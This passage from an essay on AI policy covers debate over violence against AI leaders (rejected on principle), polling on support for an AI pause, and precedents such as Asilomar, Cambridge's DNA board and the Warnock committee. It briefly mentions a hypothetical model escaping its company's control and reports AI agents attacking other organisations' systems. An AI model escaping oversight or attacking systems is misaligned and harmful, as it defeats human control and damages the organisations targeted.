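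Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay disagreed about how far to trust such research. One who had reviewed the literature on protests was about 80 per cent confident that violent protest does not work, but unsure whether it backfires. Others replied that few scholars want to publish evidence in favour of violence, and that successful revolutionaries often hide or justify what they did. The American Revolution, for example, was violent and succeeded. Yudkowsky limits his claim mostly to states with functioning police, which excludes many of these cases. For an AI restriction, which needs the votes of legislators who do not want to seem to reward attackers, the evidence supports his claim, but less strongly than the 53 and 26 per cent figures suggest.

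### Principle, and what follows if the law fails

Some readers disliked Yudkowsky's emphasis on whether violence would work. If firebombing a house is wrong only because it would not stop AI, then it might be right if it would. A commenter reports that Yudkowsky denied this implication when people raised it and pointed to an older essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. In it he argues that people tend to convince themselves that a rule does not apply to them when breaking it would serve a great cause, so they should keep the rule even when the argument for an exception looks sound. In the 2026 essay he emphasizes ineffectiveness partly because it should persuade readers who would doubt an appeal to his side's good morals.

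Steps 1 to 4 give enough reason against unlawful force by a lone attacker, but not against a pivotal act. Using a system that could disable every AI chip in the world would be unlawful force, but it would work everywhere, at least for a time, so those steps would give no reason against it. To rule it out, Yudkowsky would have to rely on principle, or on the danger that the system would not do what its builders wanted.

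More than one argument can support the principle. Altman has a right not to be attacked in his home, and he does not lose it because some people think his work will end in disaster. A person may use force against someone who is about to kill others, but only if the threat is clear and the force would avert it. A prediction about what a company might build years from now, which many informed people reject, does not show that one man poses a clear threat. Estlund's objection to rule by experts also implies that being right about the danger would not have given the attacker the authority to judge Altman. The unilateralist's curse gives the attacker another reason to doubt that he was right.

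"And when the Law refuses to act? What then?" asked another commenter on the essay. One reply was that Yudkowsky himself would expect extinction, and another was that defeating the American and Chinese armed forces would be much harder than winning a vote. A vote would be easier to win, but that is again an argument about effectiveness. A reply based on principle has to distinguish between the ways the law can fail.

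Sometimes the law fails because the state no longer follows it. One commenter recalled that Parliament fought Charles I in the name of laws the king was breaking. Another, who lives in Russia, described statutes so broad that everybody violates them, which lets officials punish whomever they like. People can neither predict nor avoid such force, even though officials apply it in the name of the law, so Yudkowsky's distinction does not justify it. People under such a government may have a right to resist that citizens of a democracy lack.

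A legislature that debates a restriction on AI and rejects it has not failed in a way that would justify a minority acting without a mandate. Supporters of the restriction can still strike, campaign, break minor laws openly and accept the penalty, or try again in another state or at the next election. Governments may also have emergency powers of their own. If lobbying has prevented a vote that most people want, supporters have a stronger complaint, but the remedy is to obtain the vote. These methods may fail or produce a law too late, and people who keep to them should admit this when critics ask.

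Many people would think an unlawful act permissible if it were certain to save everybody. In reality the person deciding has only an estimate, and 20 groups acting on such estimates would sooner or later cause a disaster. In the nearest realistic case, which is much smaller, an engineer sees one night that a model is escaping her company's control, cannot reach anyone with authority, and shuts down the training run against orders. She may have broken her contract and perhaps the law. But she has stopped only her own employer's system, the company can restart it in the morning, and she will be there to explain what she did.

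## How to measure public support for a restriction

People who want a binding restriction, and accept that only a legislature can impose one, have to persuade legislators that voters want it too, and most of them cite polls. On 9 September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, reported that 68 per cent of likely voters supported the Sanders–Casar proposal, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and ban superintelligence permanently. About a week later, a poll for Politico put support for a pause at 48 per cent of American adults. Opinion had probably not moved that far in a week. The pollsters had asked different questions, and both figures are easy to misread without the wording.

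### What a poll has to establish

A pollster questions a thousand or two thousand people to learn what a whole country thinks. This works well if everyone had a known chance of being picked, because the likely error from chance is then easy to calculate. If a share p of n respondents gives some answer, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a random sample of 1,320 people splits evenly on a question, the margin of error is 2.7 percentage points. In practice, pollsters give extra weight to people from groups that seldom answer, which widens the margin. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 American adults in June and July and reports a margin of 3.5 points, about what an unweighted random sample of 790 would give.

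The formula covers only errors due to chance. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) uses live interviewers to call random telephone numbers, but many firms recruit from people who have signed up to take surveys online. Weighting cannot correct for every way in which these people differ from the rest of the public, and some of them answer carelessly. In a sample of this kind that the Pew Research Center tested in 2022, 12 per cent of adults under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Careless answers may help to explain a conflict between two polls on AI. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which used an online panel of volunteers, found that 41 per cent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 or over. According to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*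 (2026), the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60. The two surveys asked different questions, but claims about what young people think of AI deserve some suspicion.

Wording can change a result as much as sampling can. In an experiment published in 1941, the pollster Donald Rugg asked one group of Americans whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy, and 62 per cent said it should not. When he asked a similar group whether the country should forbid them, only 46 per cent said it should. A question can also make a proposal seem more respectable by attributing it to experts. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports 67 per cent in favour of a pause and 16 per cent against, but the question began "Some experts have proposed" and did not mention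 that other experts disagreed.

People also readily support a policy that seems to have no drawbacks. In 2018, 57 per cent of Americans told AP-NORC that they would pay an extra dollar a month to combat climate change, but only 28 per cent would pay ten. On AI, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89 per cent support independent review of the most powerful systems and 80 per cent would let the federal government block a risky one, but neither question mentioned a drawback. Demand Progress, a campaign group, cites a poll in which 79 per cent wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, but only 57 per cent wanted more government oversight even if it slowed progress. Since these were separate proposals, the whole 22-point difference cannot be attributed to the prospect of slower progress.

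It also matters whether people care enough about a restriction to act on their opinion, which pollsters call salience. A legislator can safely ignore a large majority's view of a restriction if those people will vote on the price of food, but may fear a small minority who will vote only on AI. Finally, an answer given in the week of an alarming news story may not last. A poll is better evidence if the same question produced a similar result months earlier, and better still if the same people gave the same answers both times.

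### The polls of 2026

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55 and 77 per cent of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. The table adds the Data for Progress poll, reported by Common Dreams, and the Politico poll, which the London firm Public First conducted in six countries. The Politico poll's American results come from Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), and the results for all six countries come from Irtafax (2026). The table also includes Quinnipiac's question on safety standards, from Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), and two questions from the AI Policy Institute, which argues for stricter rules. A later poll by the communications firm Bryson Gillette comes from *Superintelligent AI Could Impact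 How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). Words in quotation marks are the pollster's own, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Sponsor (pollster) | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving "too quickly, too slowly", or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 59%, about right 33%, too slowly 6% |
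| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation? | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | Ban 21%, standards 66% |
| Data for Progress | Published 9 September | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | Support 68%, oppose 25% |
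| Politico (Public First) | 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults, and over 2,000 in each of five other countries | Is AI advanced enough that work on stronger models should pause, or should it continue because of the benefits to humanity? | US: pause 48%, continue 31%. Six countries: pause 45–51%, continue 31–40% |
| CBS News (YouGov) | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about "the speed of A.I. research and development"? | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the pace 37%, speed up 7% |
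| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop or slow "developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, keep the pace 14%, faster 5% |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | The same adults | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Yes 86% |
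| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
| Bryson Gillette | Late September | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything? | Opposed 58% |
| The Economist (YouGov) | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1% |

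Several of these questions are not about restrictions. Someone can think that AI is advancing too quickly and still oppose any law to slow it. Fox asked about the use of AI, which might make respondents think of chatbots in schools. CBS and Quinnipiac asked what companies should do, and a respondent could want them to slow down voluntarily. Only the questions about a ban, a pause on development or compulsory standards come close to what a legislature would vote on, and support for these measures ranges from 21 to 86 per cent.

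Quinnipiac's respondents were also more cautious about pace than CBS's, although the polls were only a week apart and both offered four choices. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 per cent chose to stop, compared with 12 per cent in CBS's. This is probably because Quinnipiac's question included the phrase "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives the slowdown a purpose and an end point.

### How 68 per cent and 48 per cent can both be right

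Chance cannot explain the 20-point gap between the Data for Progress and Politico polls. Random samples of their size would rarely differ by more than about three points by chance.

Part of the 20-point gap comes from people who took neither side, who made up about 7 per cent of the Data for Progress poll and 22 per cent of Politico's American sample. Among those who did choose, support was 73 per cent in the first poll (68 ÷ 93) and 61 per cent in the second (48 ÷ 79), which reduces the gap to 12 points. The samples also differed, since Data for Progress interviewed likely voters, while Public First interviewed adults in general for Politico, including people less interested in politics.

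The rest of the difference probably comes from what each question proposed. The Sanders–Casar pause would end once a regulator existed, so people who mainly wanted a regulator had reason to say yes. The question also combined the pause with a ban on superintelligence, so respondents who liked only one of the two had to decide whether to accept both. Public First's question justified its pause by suggesting that AI was already advanced enough. People who hoped better models would lead to better medicines might hesitate to agree with that, even if they were very worried about safety.

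Public First also described what a pause would give up. People asked only whether they support or oppose a bill have to imagine the alternative. In September 2026, after months of news about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems, many of them probably imagined no rules at all. In the AI Policy Institute's two questions, support for the same temporary ban depended heavily on the alternative. The ban, which would last until research proved more powerful systems safe, got 63 per cent against no regulation and 21 per cent against mandatory standards. The institute concludes that voters were rejecting a lack of regulation more than calling for prohibition, which seems right. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a similar demand for rules rather than bans in nine European countries.

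The sponsor influences a poll mainly by choosing which question to ask and which results to publish. Politico is a news outlet with no bill to promote, whereas Data for Progress works for progressive causes and was testing a bill from two progressive politicians. Its finding of 68 per cent support could still be accurate, since 63 per cent of Republicans also supported the proposal and it would be hard to get that result from a hostile public through wording alone. But a sponsor who supports a bill has little reason to test it against a milder one.

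American opponents of a pause most often cite rivalry with China, but neither question, as reported, mentioned it. Public First asked about it separately, and nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States should not fall behind other countries, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Among the same voters, 44 per cent wanted a pause and 40 per cent wanted development to continue.

Other pollsters have mentioned China in the question itself, and most respondents still chose caution. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In 2024, TIME reported that majorities of both parties chose caution when given a similar choice. But "careful" is an appealing word, and respondents can choose it without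 supporting a pause. The table includes no poll question on the harder issue of whether American companies should pause even if Chinese ones carried on.

### Changing the costs

To measure how a question's wording affects support, a pollster can divide a sample at random, give each half a different version of the question, and compare the answers. Comparing two polls by different firms can't isolate the cause of a difference because the polls differ in too many ways. With 1,000 people in each half, a difference of more than about 4.4 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. In a poll on restricting AI, one half could read only the proposal, while the other could also read that it might delay new medical treatments by two years.

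The closest large-scale survey to this concerns jobs. Before the debates of 2026, researchers surveyed 24,493 people in 11 countries, including the United States, Germany and South Korea. Social Europe (2026) reports that they asked how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers under three scenarios. Support for strict regulation was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, lower when profits rose, and lowest when new jobs appeared as well. In that last scenario, the preferred level of regulation fell below moderate for everybody except people on the left, whose preferred level was close to moderate. The scenario mattered at least as much as ideology, the strongest personal characteristic the researchers examined.

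The study is about AI in the workplace, so it cannot show how many people would give up a cap on training runs for the sake of jobs, but it does suggest that support for restrictions depends on what people think AI will do for them. In AP-NORC polling, roughly eight in ten Americans rated protecting workers as very or extremely important, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. Some people who say AI is moving too fast may therefore be thinking of their jobs. They might lose interest in a slowdown if employment held up, even if the danger of losing control of AI had grown.

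The AI Policy Institute varied the alternative to a ban on local data centres, as it had with the ban on stronger models. Support for the ban was 57 per cent when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, and 38 per cent when it was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety standards. But the regulated option also promised job protections such as retraining, so the safety standards may not explain all of the 19-point difference.

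### Whether opinion on AI is shallow

Most people may have no real opinion about AI restrictions and may invent one when a pollster asks. People certainly do this on other subjects. When George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of Cincinnati about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist, about a third gave an opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people's answers to the same policy question changed almost at random from one interview to the next.

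Support for an AI ban rises or falls by 42 points depending on the alternative, a sign that people have not firmly decided about it. More specific proposals also tend to do worse. A Harris poll in late 2022 found 82 per cent of Americans in favour of government regulation of AI, but when Monmouth University asked two months later about a federal agency like the one that approves drugs, 55 per cent were in favour and 41 per cent against. Experience of AI does not necessarily help. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) cites researchers who surveyed 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026 and concluded that using AI raises people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge.

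AI also does not seem to be a priority for most voters, since it ranked last in the poll of 1,502 registered voters that Gold reported. That result is more credible because a new group connected with Alex Bores sponsored the poll, and Bores, who campaigns for AI regulation, would presumably have liked a higher ranking. The AI Policy Institute found that 74 per cent of voters expect AI to become a more important political issue, but this is as much a prediction about other people as a statement of their own priorities.

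Some of these opinions, however, have changed little. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast, the same share as in its October poll of registered voters, although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face between the two polls. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that in 2023, 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that the share of respondents who said government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose only from 69 to 74 per cent between April 2025 and March 2026. Steady totals can still hide individuals who change their minds in opposite directions. Annenberg's summer survey could be used to test this, because 1,241 of its respondents had also taken part in the winter survey.

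General feelings about AI have changed more than support for government oversight of it. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026. Support for oversight has been strong throughout, which suggests that it does not simply depend on how people feel about the technology. It also stays high when the question is worded differently. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found between 59 and 78 per cent in favour, with supporters outnumbering opponents by at least five to two each time.

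Party leaders may test these opinions more severely than pollsters have, because many voters follow their own party when politicians take opposite sides. In January, Democrats were 10 points more likely than Republicans to tell Fox that AI was moving too quickly. After Trump rejected a slowdown, the gap was 22 to 27 points in the three polls from mid-September to early October that Hendrix breaks down by party. The questions were not identical, so this only hints at growing division. Matthew Levendusky, a political scientist quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, finds the lack of polarisation on AI striking compared with other issues and thinks "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do". If he is right, much of the present agreement could disappear once politicians take sides.

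For at least three years, polls with many different wordings have found that most Americans, in both parties, want outside control of AI companies. It is much less clear whether they would prefer a pause to a licence. Scepticism about public support therefore seems justified for particular measures, but not for the general demand for rules.

### What polls cannot do

Even a perfect poll could not settle most of the details of a statute. Nobody in these surveys chose between a threshold of 10^25 and one of 10^26 operations, and an answer would mean little if they had. Voters also disagree about who should regulate AI. In Fox's December poll, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. In May, Fox News (2026) found voters split 51 to 49 on whether the United States should coordinate its AI rules with other countries.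 A ban on superintelligence could hardly work without such coordination.

Polls do not settle trade-offs either, because people can approve of two things that conflict. Choi's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* reports that 69 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay competitive with China. Since 77 per cent of the same people wanted companies to stop or slow down, at least 46 per cent must have wanted both. Both might be possible with a treaty, but if a legislature had to choose between them, those answers would not show which one the public preferred. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar combination, with most people thinking the United States must develop AI faster than China and few wanting to stop it altogether.

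The phrase "even if this slows development" is a weak test of support because the large majority who already think AI is moving too fast would see slower development as a benefit. A stronger test would name something they would be sorry to lose, such as a medical treatment or a well-paid job. A citizens' panel could discuss such losses at length before answering.

Finally, no one is obliged to follow a poll. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers, but that April a bill to extend the checks failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. The senators who opposed it were entitled to do so, and voters who disagreed could try to remove them. A poll also doesn't give everyone the equal say that Christiano asks for, since most people are never polled, and whoever paid for the poll decides what the people who are polled can answer.

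### Checking a claim that the public supports a restriction

In April 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) told lawmakers that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". Five months later, 12 per cent of Americans told CBS that companies should stop developing it. A reader can catch most exaggerations of this kind with a few questions:

- Did the pollster ask about the restriction in the claim, or only about fear, trust or the pace of AI?
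- What else could people choose, and was there a milder rule among the options?
- Did the question name a cost that respondents would themselves regard as a loss?
- If China is the main argument against the restriction, did the question mention it?
- Who paid, and has the full questionnaire been published?
- Did the firm pick people at random or recruit volunteers, and were they adults, registered voters or likely voters?
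- How does AI rank among the issues that decide people's votes?
- Has a pollster with no stake in the matter had a similar result at another time?

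## How citizen panels and commissions can prepare a law

A citizens' panel can spend months on a question that someone answering a poll has less than a minute to consider, such as how much delay to a new medicine they would accept in return for a safer AI model. Panel members can also listen to people who disagree and propose conditions that the poll didn't offer. Panels and commissions cannot pass laws, but legislatures have sometimes turned their advice into lasting, binding rules, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, did for genetic engineering in 1977 and Britain did for embryo research in 1990.

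### The scientists' pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed that part of the work after a younger colleague, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object. Fredrickson (1991) recounts the episode in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it wrote its rules on recombinant DNA.

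By 1973 researchers could join DNA from almost any two organisms to make what they called recombinant DNA. Scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy turned to Berg. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

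Every laboratory complied with the pause on recombinant DNA experiments, though no law required it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. This is good evidence that rivals can hold back without the threat of a penalty, and some of the signatories were giving up their own experiments. But the pause covered a narrow set of experiments, and the letter calling for it promised a meeting within months to reconsider it. Most of the researchers also had reason to avoid annoying the few public funders they depended on. AI companies depend on investors, who would probably be less pleased by a pause.

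### Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg decided whom to invite. Nearly all of the 150 or so participants were molecular biologists. About 90 were American, and the others came from 12 countries. Sixteen journalists attended after promising to publish nothing until the meeting was over. Philippe Kourilsky, one of the French participants, later regretted the absence of ecologists. On the third day the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely alone and that the pause should continue until the public had a part in the decision. The participants never formally discussed the letter at the conference.

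David Baltimore, one of the organisers, had opened the meeting by warning that if the participants failed to agree, there was nobody else to turn to. That evening, several lawyers disagreed. They said that the public was paying for the research and would insist on a say, and that a scientist whose organism escaped might have to answer for it in court. In Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and around noon the next day Berg called for a show of hands. Only four or five people opposed it. One of them, Stanley Cohen, said he could not support a text without seeing its final wording.

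*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, let most recombinant DNA work resume. It proposed four levels of containment, matched to the estimated risk of each experiment and relaxed as knowledge improved. For riskier work, researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that safety did not depend on filters and air locks alone. The scientists ruled out a few experiments for the time being, including any with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

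An NIH committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules, and full guidelines followed in June 1976. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4, with air locks and showers on the way out. A P3 laboratory had to keep its air pressure lower than the pressure outside, so that air leaked in rather than out. A separate scale graded the weakness of the bacteria. At its middle level, EK2, about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could withhold grants from anyone who disobeyed, but it had no such power over private companies.

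This was good technical advice, and part of it is still in the American guidelines. But most of the people who judged the danger acceptable wanted to do the experiments, and nobody had asked the people who lived nearby.

### The Cambridge review board

Some of those neighbours lived in Cambridge, where Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, disliked the plan and called a public hearing for 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. He told Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations (transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*). After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" halt to P3 and P4 experiments (Science for the People's *Current Opinion*). Harvard and MIT agreed to the halt (Time's *Doomsday*). The council later extended it by three months (The Harvard Crimson's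 *Testing ‘God’s Law’*).

The council also wanted a board to review the research, and left the city manager, James Sullivan, to choose its members. He explained his reasons in a letter of 6 August, in the records of the City of Cambridge (1976). Some people had urged him to appoint supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others wanted a board of scientists. Sullivan replied that the city had the problem because scientists disagreed about the hazards, and that he would struggle to find knowledgeable scientists who had not made up their minds. He also saw a conflict of interest in letting scientists control experiments they wanted to perform. So he approached residents "from different walks of life".

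Sullivan's panel included a nun on the staff of a Catholic hospital's board, a structural engineer, a nurse, and a businessman who had once been mayor. None of the members did genetic research, though one was an infectious disease doctor and the city's health commissioner chaired the panel. Sullivan asked them only whether P3 experiments might harm public health in Cambridge. They met twice a week for four months and, according to Cambridge Day, heard both sides as a jury would. They found that nobody properly knew the risks or the benefits (*One city’s concern*), but recommended that the research go ahead under conditions.

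Cambridge Day attributes this partly to the evidence and partly to the more polished case made by the research's supporters. The second reason is worrying, because a panel that rewards polish will tend to favour whoever can afford it. But The Harvard Crimson found that George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, admired the board's work as much as Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, did. Wald's praise is better evidence of a fair hearing than Meselson's, because Wald's side lost.

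The council voted on 7 February 1977, less than seven weeks after the board reported. Vellucci first proposed a total ban and lost. He then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's rules, but filed an affidavit saying he still opposed the research, according to Dalton in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The 9–0 result therefore overstates the council's agreement, though it does show that a politician who had lost a fair vote could accept the outcome.

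The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work, and added several requirements:

- P3 experiments had to use bacteria weakened at least to the EK2 level, and anything the NIH considered riskier than that combination was forbidden.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include a technician and a resident with no ties to the institution.
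- Laboratories had to try to detect whether the organisms had reached their workers' intestines, and to report unusual illnesses to the city.
- A new city committee would inspect laboratories, and if the NIH later relaxed the containment for an experiment, that committee had to approve the change.
- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

The residents had mostly accepted the scientists' advice on containment, and Time called their rules only slightly stricter than the federal ones. The Asilomar statement had already recommended health checks for staff. The residents made the laboratories more accountable by adding an outsider entitled to see the results and a penalty for ignoring the rules. Sullivan's question was narrow, so the residents, like the scientists, left out the ethics of changing human genes. They also had no power over other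 towns. Councillor Barbara Ackerman warned that scientists kept out of their laboratories would work "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring suburb.

In 1981 the council voted 8–1, with Vellucci against, to extend its rules to private biotechnology firms, and it made the firms share the cost of enforcement (The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*). The industry still came to Cambridge. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strictest such ordinance in the country, and the open debate that led to it, unexpectedly made the city a good place for business. Having Harvard and MIT there must have helped a great deal too, but the history is still hard to reconcile with the claim that any binding local rule drives a technology away. The feared epidemics never came, and the federal rules were substantially looser from the end of 1978. Nobody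 could have known that in 1976, and the board should be judged on what it knew then.

Cambridge is a single, rather unusual city, where residents may live next door to biologists. Its board also had one clear question to answer, for a council that was waiting for the result. Britain offers a better test of whether the same method can settle a national dispute over morals.

### Warnock and the 14-day limit

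The first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. The technique produced embryos outside the body, including some that would never be implanted, and scientists wanted to study them. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee of inquiry. Ministers appointed its 16 members, who included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. The only embryologist, Anne McLaren, taught the others the biology.

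The committee reported in 1984. Its members could not agree on when an embryo becomes a person, so they left that question open and considered how people ought to treat an embryo. They proposed to allow research under licence for 14 days after fertilisation and to make it a crime to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory any longer. The 14-day limit had some support in biology. On about the fifteenth day, a faint line called the primitive streak appears, from which the body begins to take shape. Until then, an embryo can still split into twins, so the number of individuals it will become is not yet settled. It also has no nervous system and cannot feel pain.

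None of this proves that an embryo begins to matter morally between day 13 and day 15. The report admitted that development is continuous, and it argued for a precise limit largely to reassure the public. People who believed that a person exists from conception had no reason to accept this argument, and three committee members rejected all research on embryos. Four others would have allowed it only on embryos left over from treatment. The committee therefore approved the creation of embryos for research by nine votes to seven.

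Parliament was at first more hostile to embryo research than the committee had been. In February 1985 Enoch Powell's bill to stop the research won its main debate in the House of Commons by more than three to one, and failed only because its opponents used up the time available. Warnock's proposals would very likely have lost if the government had put them to a vote that year. Scientists and patients formed a campaign group, Progress, to explain what the research was for. Many of them began to call the embryo a "pre-embryo" during its first 14 days, which their opponents considered a trick. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, which had no power to punish anyone but gave Parliament a working example of how licensing could work.

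When the government finally introduced a bill, it offered two versions of the clause on embryo research, one banning it and one allowing it up to the limit. Parties let their MPs vote as they wished. In April 1990, a few days before the Commons voted, doctors in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested for inherited disease. MPs voted by nearly two to one to allow research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 created an authority to license and inspect clinics and laboratories. Its chair could not be a doctor or an embryo researcher. Anyone who keeps an embryo past the limit can go to prison for up to ten years.

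The committee had supplied a workable rule, but it took six years of public argument to win a majority for it. Opponents nearly defeated the rule, which gives them less reason to say that experts imposed it. People who expect dangerous AI within two or three years will answer that six years is too long, and for them the delay is the most discouraging part of the precedent.

### Why the line held, and why it may move

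Parliament returned to embryo research in 2001 and 2008 and kept the 14-day limit both times, and many other countries copied it. One reason is that anyone can check it. Warnock liked to say that everyone can count to 14, whereas people would have argued about what a rule against keeping embryos "too long" meant. The limit also let research continue, as researchers and patients wanted, while giving people who were uneasy about it a boundary backed by criminal law.

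A less flattering reason is that for 25 years the limit hardly restricted scientists, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams kept embryos growing for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Pressure to change it began soon afterwards. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket opposition to longer studies, and in 2024 Britain's licensing authority recommended a limit of 28 days. Scientists hope longer studies will show why so many pregnancies fail in the third and fourth weeks. They can also now grow embryo-like structures from stem cells, and since these begin without fertilisation, it is unclear when to start counting the days.

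Supporters of a longer limit can say that Warnock's committee meant the line for the knowledge of its time, and that Parliament would be free to redraw it. Opponents can say that they accepted a compromise which the other side wants to abandon as soon as it has to give something up. Both are right about the history. A compute threshold resembles the 14-day limit in that an inspector can check a number without settling what makes a model dangerous. But an AI restriction would face this kind of dispute much sooner, because a cap low enough to matter would cost companies a great deal from the first day. The long life of the British rule is therefore weak evidence of how long a cap would last.

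### Panels on AI

Organisers have held many citizens' panels on AI. Most recruit by sortition, which means drawing names by lot and then adjusting the group so that it matches the population in age, sex, education and so on. A deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, asks a larger sample the same questions before and after a period of briefing and discussion. These five exercises show the range:

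| Exercise | Who took part | Subject | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans from an online panel | Principles for a chatbot | Slight influence on Anthropic's models |
| Meta's Community Forum, 2023 | About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | How chatbots should behave | Advice to Meta |
| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 people drawn by lot | Events around the government's AI safety summit | Advice, with no duty on anyone to reply |
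| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people drawn by lot | Europe's approach to AI | Advice to the Belgian government |
| Taiwan's online assembly, 2024 | About 450 people, recruited by text messages to random numbers | Online fraud, including deepfakes | Fed into a law that year on fraudulent advertising |

Meta's forum was the only deliberative poll among them. Its participants became more favourable to AI as they learned about it, and most accepted chatbots that remember earlier conversations, as long as users know they do. This shift could mean that the information calmed unfounded fears or that the briefing was too favourable to AI, and the before-and-after figures cannot be used to tell which.

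Taiwan's case was the most similar to Cambridge's. Criminals were using faked videos of celebrities to sell bogus investments. Voters recognised the problem, and the government wanted a law to address it. The assembly supported requiring platforms to check who was paying for an advertisement, and the legislature passed such a requirement within months. The Belgian panel had worse timing, meeting between February and April 2024, after negotiators had agreed the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023.

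All five dealt with how people use AI or how it behaves. None was asked to choose between licensing, pausing and banning the development of more powerful systems, so they offer little evidence of what informed citizens would decide. They do show that people with no background in AI will attend, study it and produce usable proposals.

### How panels go wrong

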